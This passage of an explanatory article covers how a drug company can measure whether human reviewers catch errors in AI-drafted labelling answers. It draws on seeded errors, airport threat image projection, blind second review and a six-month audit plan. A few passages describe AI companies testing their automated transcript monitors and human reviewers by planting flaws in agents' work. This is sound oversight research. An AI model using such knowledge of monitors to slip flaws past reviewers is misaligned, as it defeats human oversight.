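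Past errors make realistic seeds, but those that reviewers corrected are a biased selection, since somebody was able to catch them. Errors that came to light later through a complaint or an audit, such as the missing driving warning, are a harder and fairer test.

The company must also decide where in the process to plant the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report on AI companies that delegate research to AI agents, proposes planting flaws across all the agents' work and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Planting flaws only in those 50 would not reveal any that the filtering had missed. In the earlier escalation example, specialists caught 70% of the defects they saw but only 42% of all defects, because some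 defects never reached them.

### Do planted errors make reviewers look too good?

Lijo warns that testing with seeded defects can overstate how well a review detects errors, and cites *Bigger Isn't Always Better* by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026). They tested five language models on 100 small code changes, each with an injected bug, and 50 real changes from public software projects. The best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

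Differences in length and poor labels probably explain much of the twelvefold gap between the scores on injected and real bugs. The median injected sample was 5 lines long and the median real one was 117, and scores fell steeply with length. Software, not people, had marked where the real bugs were. On a separate set of 50 real changes for which people had written the expected comments, the same model scored 0.364. That is still far below 0.847, so the warning holds. The study did not test human reviewers.

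Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, which is another reason people do better on tests. An unusually neat error in a familiar question may be enough to make Novak suspicious.

### What airports have learned from projected threats

Airports have used false threats to test screeners during real work for at least two decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US law requires such tests of airport screeners. It also requires clinical laboratories to process test samples alongside patients' samples, without knowing the correct results.

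The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system's target was to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags, and screeners knew that it was monitoring them.

Buser and colleagues first measured how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 images per screener when the images were hard enough, and the average over the eight half-years was 125. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score affects someone's job, took 214. As average scores rose, screeners became harder to tell apart. Scores may have risen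 because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the stored images.

The team then compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who detected more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But screeners detected projected threats at a higher rate than real items, and Buser and colleagues caution that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats probably won't catch 90% of real ones.

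Unrealistic images may explain some of this gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A common example was a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one. These problems affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. An error planted in an unsuitable labelling answer would stand out in the same way, for instance if the numbered list of warnings skipped from two to four.

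Finding a threat in a bag is also simpler than finding a missing rule in a text, because the evidence is in the picture. The airport figures are useful for planning a test, but they can't predict Novak's score.

### Rechecking approved answers

A blind second review measures the errors that remain after Novak has finished. Another specialist reviews a random sample of released answers without knowing who approved them or what was changed. If she finds no defects, the company can be 95% confident that the residual error rate is below roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or about 1% for 300 answers.

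This limit assumes that the second specialist catches every defect. If she catches 70% of them, the limit rises to about 1.4%. The company can estimate her detection rate by planting errors in her sample too. But if she caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the interval for that rate would run from 48% to 85%, and at 48% the limit would be about 2%.

She must also be able to use sources outside the company's corpus. If both specialists relied on a corpus that wrongly listed the 2021 guideline as current, they could miss the same errors, so finding no errors in 300 answers would not show that the review works.

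A sample of similar answers gives less information about the error rate than the same number of varied answers. Lijo found no errors in 140 AI-written briefs and put the error rate below 2.1%, but described treating the briefs as independent as generous, because they covered only 20 sets of company filings. If most of the 300 sampled answers cite the same ten guidelines, the company should also treat its upper limit on the error rate as optimistic.

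Many organisations state their sampling as a percentage, but for a rare defect, what they can conclude depends far more on the number of answers reviewed. A 10% sample of 200 answers contains 20, and if all 20 are sound, up to 14% of the rest could still be defective. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that cuts its review from 10% of outputs to 5% as volume grows and can still point to a documented review process.

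Lawyers run a similar check in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. They set aside the documents that software ranks as irrelevant, then read a random sample of them in an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

The drug company's equivalent of the discarded pile is the answers that no trigger sent to a specialist. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the triggers missed 40% of the defects even though the elusion rate was only 1.3%. To judge how well the triggers sort answers, the company has to compare the estimated number of defects left behind with the number found.

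Second review can also reveal whether the planted errors were too easy. Suppose Novak correctly fixes 5% of drafts and catches 65% of planted errors. If she catches real defects at the same rate, about 2.7% of answers should still be defective after her review. If the second specialist, who catches 70%, finds 18 defects in 300 answers, the true figure is closer to 8.6%, and Novak is catching only about 37% of real defects.

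### Agreement is not accuracy

In independent double review, two specialists examine the same drafts without seeing each other's decisions. This measures how consistently they apply the rules. If they often disagree, a rule may be unclear or one of them may need training. But if both relied on the 2021 guideline, they would agree on all 25 answers about later cartons and be wrong about every one.

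The overlap between the two specialists' findings can give a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. They found 23 different defects, so about two remain. The calculation assumes that a defect one specialist misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Omissions probably break this assumption, as they did for Litvak's AI reviewers, and the true number remaining would then be higher than the estimate.

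### Keeping planted errors out of real work

A planted error that reaches a planner could put the wrong warnings on a carton. Airport systems avoid the equivalent problem by revealing each test to the screener. When she reports a projected threat, the system immediately shows her that it was false, and she examines the bag again without it. If she misses the threat, the system notifies her after a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

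For labelling answers, the safest seed is an invented question that no real planner is waiting on. The software gives each seed a hidden mark that blocks its release, and someone tests the block before the first seed enters the queue. At the end of each day, the person running the test confirms that every seed has left the queue and none has entered the archive of approved answers. The audit trail should then label each seed as a test, so that an inspector doesn't mistake its review for a real one.

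If the company plants an error in a copy of a real draft, Novak has to review the original afterwards, because it may contain a real error. The company should never plant a false document in the corpus, where it could affect every answer on the subject. A hospital or bank that follows AESIA's guide for a high-risk system could only run realistic exercises outside the live queue.

Staff should know that they are tested, but not when. They should see the results and be able to dispute a planted error, since the person who planted it may have misread the rule. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. A company that plants few errors can't justify such a requirement for individuals. If Novak catches 26 of 40 and a colleague catches 30, chance could easily explain the difference. A low score may also mean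 that the manager allows too little time for each answer, which retraining Novak wouldn't fix.

Seeding errors may itself improve review by making errors more common. If the company plants them for one month and then stops, Novak may become less careful, and that month's detection rate would then overstate the share of errors Novak catches during the rest of the year.

### A six-month audit plan

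Suppose Novak reviews the 30 riskiest answers each day and the company releases the other 270 marked "not reviewed". Over 120 working days, that is 3,600 reviewed answers and 32,400 unreviewed ones. The company decides in advance to accept defects in at most 3% of the reviewed answers, measured after review, and at most 5% of the unreviewed ones. These limits, like the rest of the plan, are illustrative.

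| Measure | Sample | Continue | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100 seeded errors, half of them omissions | 80 or more caught | 60 to 79 | Fewer than 60 |
| Residual error, reviewed answers | Blind second review of 300 | 0 to 2 defective | 3 to 11 | 12 or more |
| Error rate, unreviewed answers | Blind review of 300 | 0 to 5 defective | 6 to 16 | 17 or more |
| False corrections | 50 answers that Novak changed | 0 or 1 made worse | 2 or more | See the rule on injury below |
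| Agreement | 50 drafts, two specialists separately | No pass mark | Every disagreement | Not used |

The thresholds follow from the limits. If at most 10% of drafts are defective, Novak has to catch at least 70% of the defective ones so that no more than 3% of all drafts are defective after her review. If she catches 80 of 100 seeds, the confidence interval for her catch rate starts at 71%, above the required 70%. If she catches fewer than 60, the whole interval is below 70%.

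The company assumes that the checker catches 70% of defects in the second reviews. On that assumption, finding two defects in 300 reviewed answers puts the upper limit on the residual error rate just under 3%, while finding 12 puts even the lower limit above 3%. A company with a true residual error rate of 1% would still find three or more defects in about one half-year out of three, so three defects warrant an investigation rather than suspension.

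If a released answer omits a warning and someone could be injured as a result, the head of quality suspends the assistant for that topic the same day, regardless of the counts.

The quality unit runs the audit, because the head of labelling manages Novak's queue and has an interest in the result. A specialist from another site writes the seeds, and others do the second reviews. Before the half-year begins, the quality unit gives the company's internal auditors the thresholds and a sealed list of the seeds, so that nobody can leave out an unfavourable result later. An inspector can then compare the list with the audit trail and reread 30 of the sampled answers herself.

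During an investigation, two specialists approve every answer about patient warnings while the quality unit looks for the cause and rechecks another 300 answers. Suspension goes further:

1. The head of quality switches off the assistant for the topic, and planners send their questions directly to a specialist.
2. The company reopens the answers released since the last successful audit, starting with cartons that are not yet on the market.
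3. The quality unit identifies the cause, such as an outdated corpus, a poor screen or a queue that is too long, and the responsible manager fixes it.
4. The assistant returns only after a new round of seeds and a new sample, taken in a trial without release to planners, both reach the "continue" range.

The company sometimes needs to test again before six months have passed. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends extra scrutiny after events such as a material change in the model or its data, a jump in the number of overrides, complaints, or entry into a new jurisdiction. Test results from before such an event may no longer apply.

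The plan is time-consuming. At ten minutes per review and half an hour to write each seed, it takes about 180 hours, compared with the 600 hours Novak spends on her ordinary reviews. A smaller company could spread the samples over a year, but might then take twice as long to discover that its review had stopped working.

### Has anyone published such results?

No regulator or company appears to have published what share of errors its staff catch in language-model drafts during everyday work. The available figures come from experiments, such as the 44% detection rate in *EduPanel* and the third of errors that physicians caught in simulated patient messages.

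AI companies have let outsiders plant failures to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no company that has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, which ran some of the tests on the monitors.

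Regulators may soon ask for more evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that in March 2026, 12 US states were piloting a tool for examining how insurers use AI, and that insurers should expect requests for their testing and audit records. These requests don't require insurers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, although an examiner could ask for that figure.

A company has reason to keep a figure like 65% private, since a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it after the next bad carton. The airport that supplied 1.2 million test results faced a similar problem. It let researchers publish their analysis but kept the data confidential, and the researchers did not name the airport. Hospitals and drug companies could likewise pool their results through a university or a regulator. Outsiders would then learn how well such review usually works, but an inspector would still need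 the company's own figures to judge Novak's review.
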